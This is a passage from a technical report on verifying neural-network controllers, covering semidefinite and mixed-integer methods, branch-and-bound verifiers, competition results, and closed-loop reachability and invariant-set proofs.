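We can get around this by giving every product its own variable. In the running example, $v$ is the vector with entries $1, x, h_1, h_2$, and the 4-by-4 matrix $P=vv^{\top}$ contains all their products. The condition $h_1(h_1-x)=0$ then becomes a linear constraint that two entries of $P$ are equal. $P$ is also positive semidefinite, meaning that $w^{\top}Pw\ge0$ for every vector $w$, and has rank 1. The relaxation keeps $P$ positive semidefinite but drops the rank condition. This leaves a convex problem, called a semidefinite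 program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) explains that the bound from a semidefinite relaxation is exact if and only if the relaxed problem has an optimal solution of rank 1.

In the running example, this more complex relaxation gives a looser bound than the linear program, −0.309 against −0.25. This is because no constraint involves the product $h_1h_2$, so the two neurons are linked only through $x$, as they already were in the linear program, and the triangle is tighter for a single neuron.

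The semidefinite program wins once it includes products of constraints from different neurons. Every factor below is non-negative in a real run, so these two inequalities are valid:

$$h_1\,(h_2-x+0.5)\ge0,\qquad h_2\,(h_1-x)\ge0 .$$

Add them, and use $h_1^2=xh_1$ and $h_2^2=xh_2-0.5h_2$ to remove the terms with $x$:

$$\tfrac12(h_1-h_2)\ \ge\ h_1^2+h_2^2-2h_1h_2 .$$

The right-hand side is $(h_1-h_2)^2$. In the relaxation its three terms are separate matrix entries, but their combination is still at least 0 because the matrix is positive semidefinite. So $h_1-h_2\ge0$, which is the exact answer. This argument doesn't work in the linear program, which has no variables for the products.

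The relaxation is guaranteed to be exact only for special networks. Azuma and colleagues give conditions for a single neuron, for one hidden layer with an ellipsoidal input set, and for one hidden layer with a box input set if each neuron has an input that no other neuron uses. They also note that DeepSDP, the relaxation they study, is generally less accurate than some other methods.

*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, allows each unstable neuron to share inputs with at most one other. A larger semidefinite relaxation is then exact if the shared inputs act through a single number, each neuron's private inputs can switch it on or off whatever the shared ones do, and the objective meets a further condition. A fully connected controller will rarely qualify,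 since its first-layer neurons normally all share the same sensors. Even the running example does not qualify, because its neurons have no private inputs.

The computation required grows quickly with network size because the matrix has a row and a column for every neuron. The pedestrian network has 128 hidden neurons and two uncertain inputs, so its matrix has 131 rows and 8,646 distinct entries, while the linear program has 258 variables. Doubling the width of both layers roughly doubles the number of variables in the linear program but quadruples the number of matrix entries. At 10,000 neurons the matrix has about 50 million entries, and Chiu and colleagues describe the relaxation as prohibitive beyond that size, even with specialised solvers and hardware.

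Semidefinite relaxations of deep networks need tight pre-activation bounds to work well. Solving a semidefinite program for every hidden bound takes too much computation, so the bounds usually come from a weaker method. This problem affects smaller networks too.

### Semidefinite bounds inside propagation

SDP-CROWN (2025) achieves some of the tightness of a semidefinite relaxation without solving a semidefinite program. It is designed for errors bounded in Euclidean norm, which α-CROWN's boxes approximate poorly.

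SDP-CROWN bounds each layer's pre-activations with both a box and an axis-aligned ellipsoid. The linear bound then has to hold only where the two overlap, which allows a tighter constant term. SDP-CROWN computes that constant with a formula derived from the semidefinite relaxation and leaves the rest of the backward pass unchanged.

SDP-CROWN's weak point is that it requires ellipsoids whose axes align with the coordinate axes. Multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, so the method has to enclose the result in an axis-aligned one. In the running example, its formula encloses the diagonal segment of pre-activations in a disc of radius $\sqrt2$, which contains the entire box and so adds no constraint beyond it.

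The affine-image version by Chiu and colleagues keeps the tilted shape. It represents the pre-activations as the set of points $Wx+b$ with $x$ in the previous layer's ellipsoid, which in the example is the segment itself. It also adjusts the slopes of the linear bound freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN.

Done exactly, this would bring back an expensive condition, that a number $\sigma$ is at least as large as every eigenvalue of an $n$-by-$n$ matrix $M$. The method instead requires

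$$\sigma\ \ge\ M_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{l_j}{l_i}\,|M_{ij}|\qquad\text{for every row } i,$$

with positive weights $l$ that it tunes along with everything else. This guarantees the eigenvalue condition and takes only row sums, which a GPU computes quickly. It is stricter than necessary, so the resulting bound is valid but somewhat looser.

The table gives the share of images that each method certified against Euclidean errors, for four classifiers trained without a limit on how fast the output can change.

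| Classifier | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 3% | 42% | 69% | 98% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| Colour photographs, ordinary training | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 75.5% |
| Colour photographs, adversarial training | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 63.5% |

The affine-image version took between 4 and 25 seconds per image on these networks, while α-CROWN took about 2.5. On networks trained so that their output changes slowly, the original SDP-CROWN already performed well, and the affine-image version added between 2 and 11.5 percentage points.

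All of these tests used image classifiers, and the gain for a controller could be much smaller. With only two uncertain position coordinates, the corners of a box are just $\sqrt2$ times as far from its center as the edge of the disc inside it, so there is less looseness to remove at the input.

### Mixed-integer programs

A relaxation can stay inconclusive however much one tightens it. Exact methods bring back the on/off choices that the linear program gave up. The most direct way is a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The formulation that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used for this in 2019 gives each unstable neuron a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1:

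$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,\delta,\qquad h\le z-l\,(1-\delta).$$

If $\delta=1$, the constraints force $h=z$ with $z\ge0$, so the neuron is on. If $\delta=0$, they force $h=0$ with $z\le0$, so it is off. Tighter pre-activation bounds make the program tighter, and also smaller because they leave fewer unstable neurons.

The solver starts with the relaxed version, the triangle program, which gives −0.25 for the running example. It then picks a neuron and solves two cases, one with the neuron fixed on and one with it fixed off.

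The choice of which neuron to split first matters a lot. If the solver starts with the second neuron, one split settles the question: when that neuron is off, $h_2=0$ and the minimum is 0, and when it is on, $x\ge0.5$ and the minimum is 0.5. If the solver starts with the first neuron instead, both cases still give −0.25, because the second neuron's triangle keeps its old limits of −1.5 and 0.5. The solver then has to split again or recompute those limits.

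Mixed-integer solvers are mature, easy to use and well suited to small ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN, the verifier described below, switches to a mixed-integer program for some smaller networks, using tight bounds from α-CROWN. Li and colleagues argue that mixed-integer solvers scale poorly to larger problems because they make little use of GPUs. The formulation also requires piecewise-linear activations, so it can't handle a tanh in the output layer.

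### SMT solvers and trained controllers

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. They check whether any input satisfies a list of conditions, one of which is that the network violates the property being verified. If no input satisfies them all, the property holds.

Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method to ReLUs. It temporarily lets a neuron's input and output violate the ReLU rule, repairs violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into on and off cases only if repairs keep failing, so it could leave many neurons unsplit in the ACAS Xu networks. Those networks closely resemble a Q-network. They take five measurements of the two aircraft and score five possible advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex.

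Some newer tools, such as NeuralSAT, also record the combination of on/off choices behind each contradiction so that the search never repeats it. In the running example, the first neuron can't be off while the second is on. Once the tool has recorded this, it sets the second neuron to off whenever the first is off. In a network with hundreds of neurons, one such rule can remove a large part of the search.

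### Branch and bound with fast bounds

Mixed-integer solvers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again only where the bound is inconclusive. The fastest verifiers do the same, but compute the bounds by bound propagation instead of solving a linear program for each case.

Splitting the running example at $x=0$ shows why that can be a good trade. The verifier recomputes all the limits in each half.

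| Part of the box | First neuron | Second neuron | Linear lower bound on $Q$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1\le x\le0$ | Always off | Always off | $0$ | 0 |
| $0\le x\le1$ | Always on | Unstable, limits −0.5 and 0.5 | $x-0.5x$ | 0 |

The lower of the two bounds is 0, which is exact. Bounding each half of the box separately takes little compute and gives a tighter result than the full linear program, which gives −0.25 on the whole box. The bounds must keep track of $x$, though. Interval arithmetic doesn't, and it still gives −0.5 for the right half.

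α,β-CROWN is the best-known verifier of this type. Its procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Bound the whole problem with α-CROWN, and stop if the bound already proves the property.
2. Otherwise, split an input's range in two, or split an unstable neuron into an on case and an off case.
3. Bound all the new cases together on the GPU, and discard each one whose bound proves the property.
4. Repeat with whatever is left, until no cases remain, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

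Splitting a neuron takes an extra trick, because "this neuron is on" isn't usually a limit on any one input. Suppose the verifier puts the first neuron of the example in its on case and keeps the old limits for the second. Propagation gives

$$Q(x)\ \ge\ x-0.25(x+1)=0.75x-0.25 .$$

Over the whole box this can be as low as −1, at $x=-1$, where the neuron is actually off. To make use of the condition $x\ge0$, subtract $\beta x$ for some $\beta\ge0$. This can only lower the right-hand side within the case, so the bound stays valid there:

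$$Q(x)\ \ge\ (0.75-\beta)\,x-0.25 .$$

With $\beta=0.75$, the bound is −0.25 at every $x$. The same method shows that the second neuron's pre-activation is at least −0.5 in this case, and with that limit the bound reaches 0. In the verifier's name, β stands for these multipliers and α for the slopes. Gradient ascent tunes both together. Each new case starts from the values tuned for the case it was split from, so a few steps are normally enough.

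Combining better bounds with splitting can also certify more images. When Chiu and colleagues used their affine-image bound in this procedure, the share of certified images rose from 69% to 86.5% on the ordinarily trained digit classifier and from 39.5% to 49% on the adversarially trained photograph classifier. The same kind of search with its usual bounds certified 29.5% and 12.5%, respectively.

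If a verifier runs out of time, the controller can still use the lowest bound among the remaining and discarded cases, which is a certified bound on the Q-value. This bound is at least as good as the one from before the splitting if each case keeps the better of its own bound and its parent's.

### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

For a controller with few sensors, splitting the inputs is usually the better choice. Halving the range of one position coordinate narrows the limits of many neurons at once, and the neurons that become stable no longer contribute any error. For neurons that stay unstable, the triangle's largest error is at most a quarter of $u-l$, so it shrinks as the limits narrow. Input splitting also works for any activation function, including tanh.

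The number of pieces depends heavily on the number of uncertain inputs. To cut every range into 16 equal parts takes:

- 256 small boxes for the pedestrian controller, which has two uncertain inputs
- about a million for ACAS Xu, which has five
- $16^{28{,}224}$ for the four frames of the Pong controller, if every pixel is uncertain

Halving each pixel's range just once would give $2^{28{,}224}$ boxes. Halving only a few pixels' ranges achieves little, because each pixel has a small effect on any neuron. Verifiers of image networks therefore split neurons instead. The search can still double with every split, but its size doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels, and a proof may require splitting only some of the unstable neurons. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLU neurons on larger networks.

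In practice, a verifier splits a box further only if its bound is still inconclusive, so the boxes can differ in size. That resolution therefore takes at most 256 boxes, and many problems need far fewer.

A controller could realistically do a modest, fixed amount of splitting between decisions. Fast-Lin takes about 1.5 ms per box, so bounding 16 small boxes for the pedestrian network one after another would take about 25 ms, close to the 27 ms estimated for the full LP. That fits at ten decisions a second but just misses the 20 ms limit at fifty, though batching the boxes should reduce the time. Searching until every case is settled is less realistic at run time because nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

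### Results on control benchmarks

The best public evidence on exact verification comes from an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or producing a counterexample within that limit.

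One entrant, SuperSimple, is deliberately basic. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. Comparing its proofs with those of α,β-CROWN gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. A dash means the results list no solved instances for SuperSimple.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Of which proofs | Proofs by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 186 | 139 | 54 |
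| Safety certificates for control tasks (cersyve) | 2–6 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 60 | 60 | 59 | 14 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 6 | 80 | 80 | 68 | — |
| Adaptive cruise control | not stated | 50 | 50 | 34 | — |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 127 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved every instance of the five control benchmarks. Without splitting, optimised linear bounds proved only 39% of the ACAS Xu properties that hold, and 24% of the taxiing ones. The ACAS Xu properties cover much larger regions than ordinary sensor error does, so a certificate for one noisy reading should be easier than these figures suggest.

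SuperSimple's zero in the image row was almost guaranteed, because the benchmark excludes the images that plain CROWN can verify. Still, α,β-CROWN left a fifth of those instances unsolved, and it solved 38 of 60 in another set of image problems chosen partly for their difficulty.

ACAS Xu also shows how much faster verification has become. The original verification took from seconds to days per property, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds, and three tools solved all 186 instances. α,β-CROWN typically needed a third of a second to find a counterexample and up to about 2.5 seconds for a proof, though one hard property took 12.9 seconds. On the safety certificates, most of its proofs took between one and two seconds. The organisers subtract each tool's start-up time, which was another 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN. These times are practical for checking a design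 before deployment but too long for most control loops.

The tools differed most on the quadrotor benchmark. α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, solved all 80 instances, and no other tool proved any. Two developers built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code, and its overall score was within 3% of the winner's.

Two of the other benchmarks help show what makes a problem hard. One converts 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables each, into networks, much as Sälzer and Lange do in their hardness proof. Four tools solved them all, so NP-completeness did not stop those tools on formulas of this size. The other benchmark takes existing problems, including some from ACAS Xu, and rewrites each network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances, but SuperSimple solved only 52.

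In the cruise control results, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties and two other tools reported counterexamples to 17, so at least one property has both a proof and a counterexample. This is probably a borderline case, since under the rules a counterexample that breaks the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ earns full points and doesn't count against another tool's proof.

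## Certifying the controller in closed loop

An exact verifier can prove that a cruise controller brakes for every reading in a given box. Whether the car stops in time also depends on where it is at each later reading. A proof about the closed loop therefore needs a model of the controlled system and must bound the state at every step.

The usual approach computes a sequence of reachable sets. It starts from a set of possible states, computes a set containing every state the closed-loop system could reach one step later, then repeats from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no trajectory reaches one. But the bounds are loose, so each computed set is larger than the true one, and the next step starts from that overestimate.

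### How the error grows from step to step

Take a system with one state variable, $x'=x+u$, where $x'$ is the value of $x$ one step later. Suppose $x$ starts anywhere between −1 and 1, and a certified bound shows that the controller's output $u$ is within 0.1 of $-0.5x$ for every state reached.

The simplest calculation bounds $u$ separately. If $x$ is between $-r$ and $r$, then $|u|$ is at most $0.5r+0.1$. Adding the worst cases for $x$ and $u$ gives the next set a radius of $1.5r+0.1$.

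The alternative is to substitute the bound on $u$ into the system before looking for the worst case. This gives $x'=0.5x+e$ with $|e|\le0.1$, so the next radius is only $0.5r+0.1$.

| Step | Radius with $u$ bounded separately | Radius with $u$'s dependence on $x$ kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.85 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 69 | 0.201 |

Both columns are sound and use the same bound on the same controller. The first column makes a stable system appear to diverge because it pairs $x=1$ with $u=0.6$, although the controller's output at $x=1$ is at most −0.4. Interval arithmetic also pairs values that cannot occur together when it bounds the neurons of a network, but here the error recurs at every time step.

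The example favors the first method because it holds the slack in the bound on $u$ at 0.1. With a real network, the slack would grow as the set grows. The second method benefits from shrinking sets, because its bounds tighten as the set shrinks.

The same calculation can include sensor error. If the controller acts on a reading with an error of up to $\varepsilon$, and $u$ is within 0.1 of −0.5 times the reading, the next radius is $0.5r+0.5\varepsilon+0.1$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the radii are 1, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, and approach 0.4. The bound holds even if an attacker chooses a new error at every step, whereas CARRL's certificate covers a single bad reading.

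### Reach-LP

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, extend the second calculation to any linear system $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+c$. Their method is called Reach-LP. It starts by running CROWN over the current set, which gives a lower and an upper linear function for each control input:

$$\underline K x+\underline k\ \le\ \pi(x)\ \le\ \overline K x+\overline k .$$

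The next set will be a polytope, a region with flat faces, and the user picks the directions in which the faces point. For a face with direction $a$, the method needs an upper limit on

$$a^{\top}x_{t+1}=a^{\top}Ax+a^{\top}B\,\pi(x)+a^{\top}c .$$

Each control input has a coefficient in $a^{\top}B$. If the coefficient is positive, the method replaces the input with its upper linear function, and if it is negative, with its lower one. Call the resulting mixture $K_a x+k_a$. Then

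$$a^{\top}x_{t+1}\ \le\ \underbrace{a^{\top}(A+BK_a)}_{m^{\top}}\,x\ +\ \underbrace{a^{\top}(Bk_a+c)}_{n}.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $x$, so maximizing it over the current polytope is a linear program, with one program per face. In the one-state example, $A=B=1$ and both linear functions have slope −0.5, which gives $m=0.5$ and $n=0.1$ for the upper face.

These programs are much smaller than the ones for the full LP bound, because CROWN has already eliminated the neurons and the only variables left are the state coordinates. A box in two dimensions needs four programs per step, each with two variables.

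If the current set is a box with centre $\hat x$ and half-widths $\varepsilon_i$, the maximum has a closed form,

$$m^{\top}\hat x+\sum_i\varepsilon_i|m_i|+n ,$$

which is the formula that ended the backward pass in linear bound propagation. On a two-state system, five steps took 0.017 seconds with the formula and 0.229 seconds with an LP solver, and the sets were identical. So the fastest version of Reach-LP doesn't solve any linear programs.

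Two refinements make the method usable on real machines. It first widens the region given to CROWN by the sensor error, then treats sensor noise and outside disturbances with known limits as constants at their worst values. Actuator limits are harder to handle because clipping $u$ to a minimum and a maximum is not linear. Everett and colleagues write the clipping as two extra ReLU layers at the end of the network, a technique from an earlier method, Reach-SDP. The lower lines for those two layers must have slope zero, or the bounds could exceed the actuator limits.

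### The shape of each set

Some of the growth has nothing to do with the network. The standard test system in this field is the double integrator, a mass moving along a line:

$$\text{position}'=\text{position}+\text{speed}+0.5u,\qquad \text{speed}'=\text{speed}+u .$$

Suppose position and speed both start between −1 and 1, and $u=0$. The possible starting states form a square of area 4. After one step they form a parallelogram, also of area 4, but the smallest axis-aligned box around it has area 8. Half of that box is unreachable, but the next step of the analysis has to start from all of it.

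More faces give a tighter bound. In this case, adding one pair of faces that keeps position minus speed between −1 and 1 describes the parallelogram exactly. Everett and colleagues found that the sets shrank as they went from 4 faces to 8 and then 35, and that computing time grew in proportion to the number of faces. Good directions for the faces are easy to guess in two dimensions, but Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) warn in *Reach-SDP* that finding them can be prohibitively hard for systems with many states, and suggest ellipsoids instead.

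### Reach-SDP and the price of tighter sets

Reach-SDP computes the same kind of set with one semidefinite program per face. It uses the exact description of the ReLU from the previous section ($h\ge0$, $h\ge z$ and $h^2=zh$) and adds a constraint for every pair of neurons:

$$(h_j-h_i)^2\le(h_j-h_i)(z_j-z_i).$$

This constraint holds because a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. It links neurons to each other, which the triangle relaxation can't do. In the running example from the earlier sections, the two pre-activations always differ by 0.5, so the constraint becomes $(h_1-h_2)^2\le0.5(h_1-h_2)$. Action 1's Q-value must therefore lie between 0 and 0.5, which is the exact range, whereas the full LP gave −0.25 to 0.75.

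To bound a face, Reach-SDP looks for a proof that $a^{\top}x_{t+1}\le b$:

1. Write the current set and all the neuron constraints as quadratic expressions that are never negative in a real run.
2. Give each expression a weight and add them up.
3. Choose the weights so that the sum plus $a^{\top}x_{t+1}-b$ is never positive, whatever values the states and neurons take. This is a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. Since the first part is never negative in a real run, $a^{\top}x_{t+1}-b$ can't be positive there.
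4. Among all weights that work, find those that give the smallest $b$.

The matrix has one row per state, one per neuron, two per control input, and one for the constant. That makes 15 rows for a double integrator with a ten-neuron controller, and 77 for a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) with six states, three control inputs and 64 neurons.

Everett and colleagues compared the two methods on the double integrator, using a controller with two hidden layers of five neurons each. The error in the table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1. The methods in the first two rows bound the controller separately from the system.

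| Method | Seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, output bounded separately | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Interval bounds with splitting, output bounded separately | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, starting set cut into 16 cells | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, starting set cut into 16 cells | 670 | 12 |

The errors look very large partly because the controller steers every state towards the origin, which makes the true set very small. An error of 34 means that the box is about six times too wide in each direction.

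Keeping the dependence on the state cut the error by a factor of about 400 between the first row and the third, and took no extra time. Reach-SDP was then 7.7 times tighter than Reach-LP but about 2,500 times slower. (The paper's caption gives 4,000, which doesn't match its own figures.)

The starting set can also be split into cells. Each cell goes through all the steps separately, and the reachable set is the union of the results. Reach-LP with 16 cells had about a sixth of plain Reach-SDP's error and took about 1/160 of the time. Given 42 seconds, it is far better to run a fast bound on many small cells than a slow bound on one large cell, at least with two states. Cutting each range into four gives 16 cells here but 4,096 cells for six states. Everett and colleagues also tried a selective version that splits only the cell whose computed sets extend furthest beyond simulated trajectories.

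The speed advantage depends a lot on the implementation. With an LP solver in place of the formula, the 16 cells took 3.3 seconds, only 13 times faster than Reach-SDP. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reported ten times less conservatism than Reach-SDP in half the time.

For readers interested in reinforcement learning, a bigger reservation is that this controller and the drone controllers in both papers learned by imitation instead. This one had ten neurons and learned from 2,420 examples produced by model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead by optimisation and applies the first planned action. A policy trained by trial and error can switch more abruptly between actions, and linear bounds fit abrupt changes badly. Later evidence on such policies is mixed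 at best.

Reach-LP scales well. For a network with ten hidden layers of five neurons each, it took under 0.75 seconds, while Reach-SDP took more than 800. For a six-state quadrotor with sensor and motion noise, Reach-LP computed 12 reachable sets, covering 1.2 seconds of flight, in 0.11 seconds on a desktop processor. The quadrotor acts every 0.1 seconds, so this is nearly fast enough to repeat before every action. For a model of part of the International Space Station, with 270 states and three control inputs, it took about 25 seconds.

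### Working backwards from an obstacle

Proofs that use forward sets can fail even with tighter bounds on the network. For example, a robot may pass a pillar on the left or the right, depending on where it started. Every trajectory is safe, but a convex set that contains both groups of trajectories also contains the pillar, so the proof fails. Splitting the starting set into cells can separate the groups, unless a cell contains starting points from both.

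Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, start from the pillar instead and ask which states lead into it. If the robot doesn't start in any of those states, it is safe. Running a network backwards is awkward, because a ReLU output of 0 could have come from any negative input and weight matrices often have no inverse. Their method, BReach-LP, gets around this with forward bounds:

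1. Ignore the network and find every state from which *some* allowed control input leads into the obstacle in one step. Two linear programs per state coordinate give a box around these states.
2. Run CROWN on that box to get linear bounds on what the network would do there.
3. Solve two more linear programs per coordinate, now requiring the control input to respect those bounds. This shrinks the box.

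Suppose the one-state system has an obstacle between 2 and 3, and the actuator can produce any $u$ from −4 to 4. The first step finds the states from which some allowed $u$ reaches the obstacle, which form the box from −2 to 7. If CROWN again bounds $u$ to within 0.1 of $-0.5x$ throughout that box, then $x'=0.5x+e$ with $|e|\le 0.1$, and $x'$ can land in the obstacle only if $x$ is between 3.8 and 6.2. A system that starts between −1 and 1 therefore can't hit the obstacle at the next step. For later steps, the method repeats the calculation with 3.8 to 6.2 as the new target.

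The same calculation works for a goal, but it must underestimate the set of states instead of overestimating it. The set for an obstacle must include every state that might lead there, while the set for a goal may include only states that lead there for every $u$ within the bounds, which here means 4.2 to 5.8. Mixing the two up would make the certificate unsound.

Errors also build up when the sets are computed backwards in time. Rober and colleagues therefore add a second round of linear programs that refines the sets over several steps, which reduced the overestimate by up to 88%. They also certified a ground robot in a collision-avoidance scene where Reach-LP's forward sets failed to certify it.

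### Nonlinear systems

The dynamics of real machines are rarely linear. A pendulum's equation of motion contains the sine of its angle, and a drone's contains products of sines, cosines and speeds. Everett and colleagues extended Reach-LP to polynomial systems by relaxing the polynomial terms with a semidefinite program, but the reachable sets they computed for a simple oscillator with a cubic term were noticeably looser than those for linear systems.

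Most current tools use Taylor models instead. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain the error. For angles between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, $\sin x$ is within 0.021 of the straight line $x$, but within 0.0003 of $x-x^3/6$. The polynomial follows the curve, so the tool treats only the small remaining error as unknown.

Taylor models also handle continuous time. A digital controller reads the sensors, sets a control input and holds it until the next reading. The machine keeps moving during that interval, and a car, for example, could hit something. The tools therefore bound the solution of the system's differential equation over the whole interval.

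The analysis also has to include the network. POLAR passes Taylor models through it neuron by neuron, so that the control input is a polynomial too. CROWN-Reach, from the developers of α,β-CROWN, computes CROWN's linear bounds for the whole network and substitutes them into the Taylor model of the machine. Either way, the state at each step remains a function of the starting state, plus an interval. This extends the idea behind the second column of the first table to many steps. CROWN-Reach also splits the starting set where necessary and analyses the pieces in parallel.

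### What the tools can prove in 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools of this kind. POLAR first took part in the edition described by Manzanas Lopez (2022) but was not among the four entrants in the latest one. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 benchmarks using the same hardware. The table shows how many seconds each of three tools took to prove some of these benchmarks.

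| Benchmark | States | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle robot | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | no proof | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor altitude | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |
| Navigation, ordinary reinforcement learning | 4 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | no proof |
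| Navigation, robust reinforcement learning | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking, reinforcement learning | 4 | 40 s | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | 227 (smaller starting set) | no proof | no proof |

The navigation rows are the most useful here because they compare two controllers with the same architecture and the same task, reaching a goal without touching an obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took about 180 times as long to check the ordinary controller as the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach had to split its starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller, against 25 for the other. How a policy was trained can evidently matter more than which tool is used to check it.

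The docking controller, also trained by reinforcement learning, has gone another year without a proof of safety, although its motion is nearly linear and simulated trajectories look safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the rule is nonlinear in the position and velocity coordinates that the tools track. CORA's reachable set also grew enormously over the 40 steps, so the rule may not be the only problem. JuliaReach proved the controller safe after halving the range of starting velocities.

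Cart-pole is hard for a different reason. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds contain 500 decisions, and the sets can grow at each one. The quadrotor benchmark has three times as many state variables but only 50 decisions. Even CORA verified cart-pole only when the starting range of each state variable was cut to 40% of its width. CARRL restored a perfect score under attack in simulation on the same kind of task, which suggests how far good simulation results can be from a proof.

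The quadrotor results show how hard it is to predict which tool will perform well. CORA took half a minute, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set 1% as wide.

A controller that chooses from a short list of actions needs separate treatment because its output jumps from one action to another. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, a closed-loop relative of ACAS Xu, the controller issues one of nine climb or descent advisories each second. CROWN-Reach bounds the advisories' scores at every step and checks that only one advisory can be selected across the whole reachable set. This is the unchanged-action certificate from the start of this report, applied to a reachable set instead of a sensor-error box. Once the advisory is certain, the aircraft's next position follows from its equations of motion.

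These runs took less than half a second each. With a pilot who always picks the middle of the allowed accelerations, the tool proved two of four starting climb rates safe over ten steps. With a pilot who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together, it proved one safe. In every other case it found a trajectory in which the aircraft came too close. The real specification lets the pilot pick any allowed acceleration at each step, so none of these proofs covers it fully. The second pilot may not be the worst case either, because the acceleration that is worst for the next second may not be worst over ten seconds.

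Whether the single pendulum is found safe depends on how the controller's updates are modelled. Three tools proved it safe, but a fourth, immrax, found a violation with the same network and starting set. immrax models the controller as updating continuously, while the other tools hold each control input for 0.05 seconds. Both results are correct for their own model, but only one of those models can match the real machine.

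None of the competition's networks had more than about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The list of proved and unproved benchmarks has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became considerably faster, going from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum.

### Proofs without a time limit

All these results hold only for a limited time. A car whose cruise controller is proved safe for five seconds may still crash in the sixth. Computing more reachable sets extends the guarantee, but a machine that runs all day would need hundreds of thousands of them.

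In the one-state system, a single one-step bound is enough to cover every future step. The state starts between −1 and 1, and the bound guarantees that after one step it is between −0.6 and 0.6, which lies inside the starting interval. The same argument applies to every later step, so the state can never leave the interval from −1 to 1.

An invariant set is a set that the loop cannot leave. If it contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe forever. In the example, the bound proves invariance for any interval around zero with a half-width $r$ of at least 0.2, or $0.2+\varepsilon$ with sensor error. Bounding $u$ separately can't prove it for any such interval, because the resulting bound on the next state, $1.5r+0.1$, is always larger than $r$.

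For a linear system and a polytope, checking invariance takes one step of Reach-LP. The set is invariant if the maximum computed for each face does not exceed that face's current position. Finding a set that passes is harder, and a simple box often fails for physical reasons. For example, no controller can make the box where position and velocity are both between −1 and 1 invariant for the double integrator with $u$ limited to the same range. In one corner, the mass is already at the edge and moving outwards at full speed, so even full braking takes it to position 1.5. A suitable set has to leave out such corners, which again requires slanted faces.

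One can also find an invariant set by computing reachable sets. If the set reached after $k$ steps fits inside the starting set, the union of all the sets from the start through step $k$ is invariant, even if some of the sets in between are larger than the starting set.

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) builds on this idea to verify agents trained by reinforcement learning. Training runs usually stop after a fixed number of steps, so the training rewards can't be used to tell whether the agent stays safe afterwards. The method encloses the reachable states in template polyhedra, which are polytopes whose faces have directions fixed in advance and can only move in or out. A mixed-integer program that encodes the ReLUs exactly finds the position of each face, and interval arithmetic bounds any nonlinear terms in the system. The method stops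 computing sets once new ones add no states to those already found.

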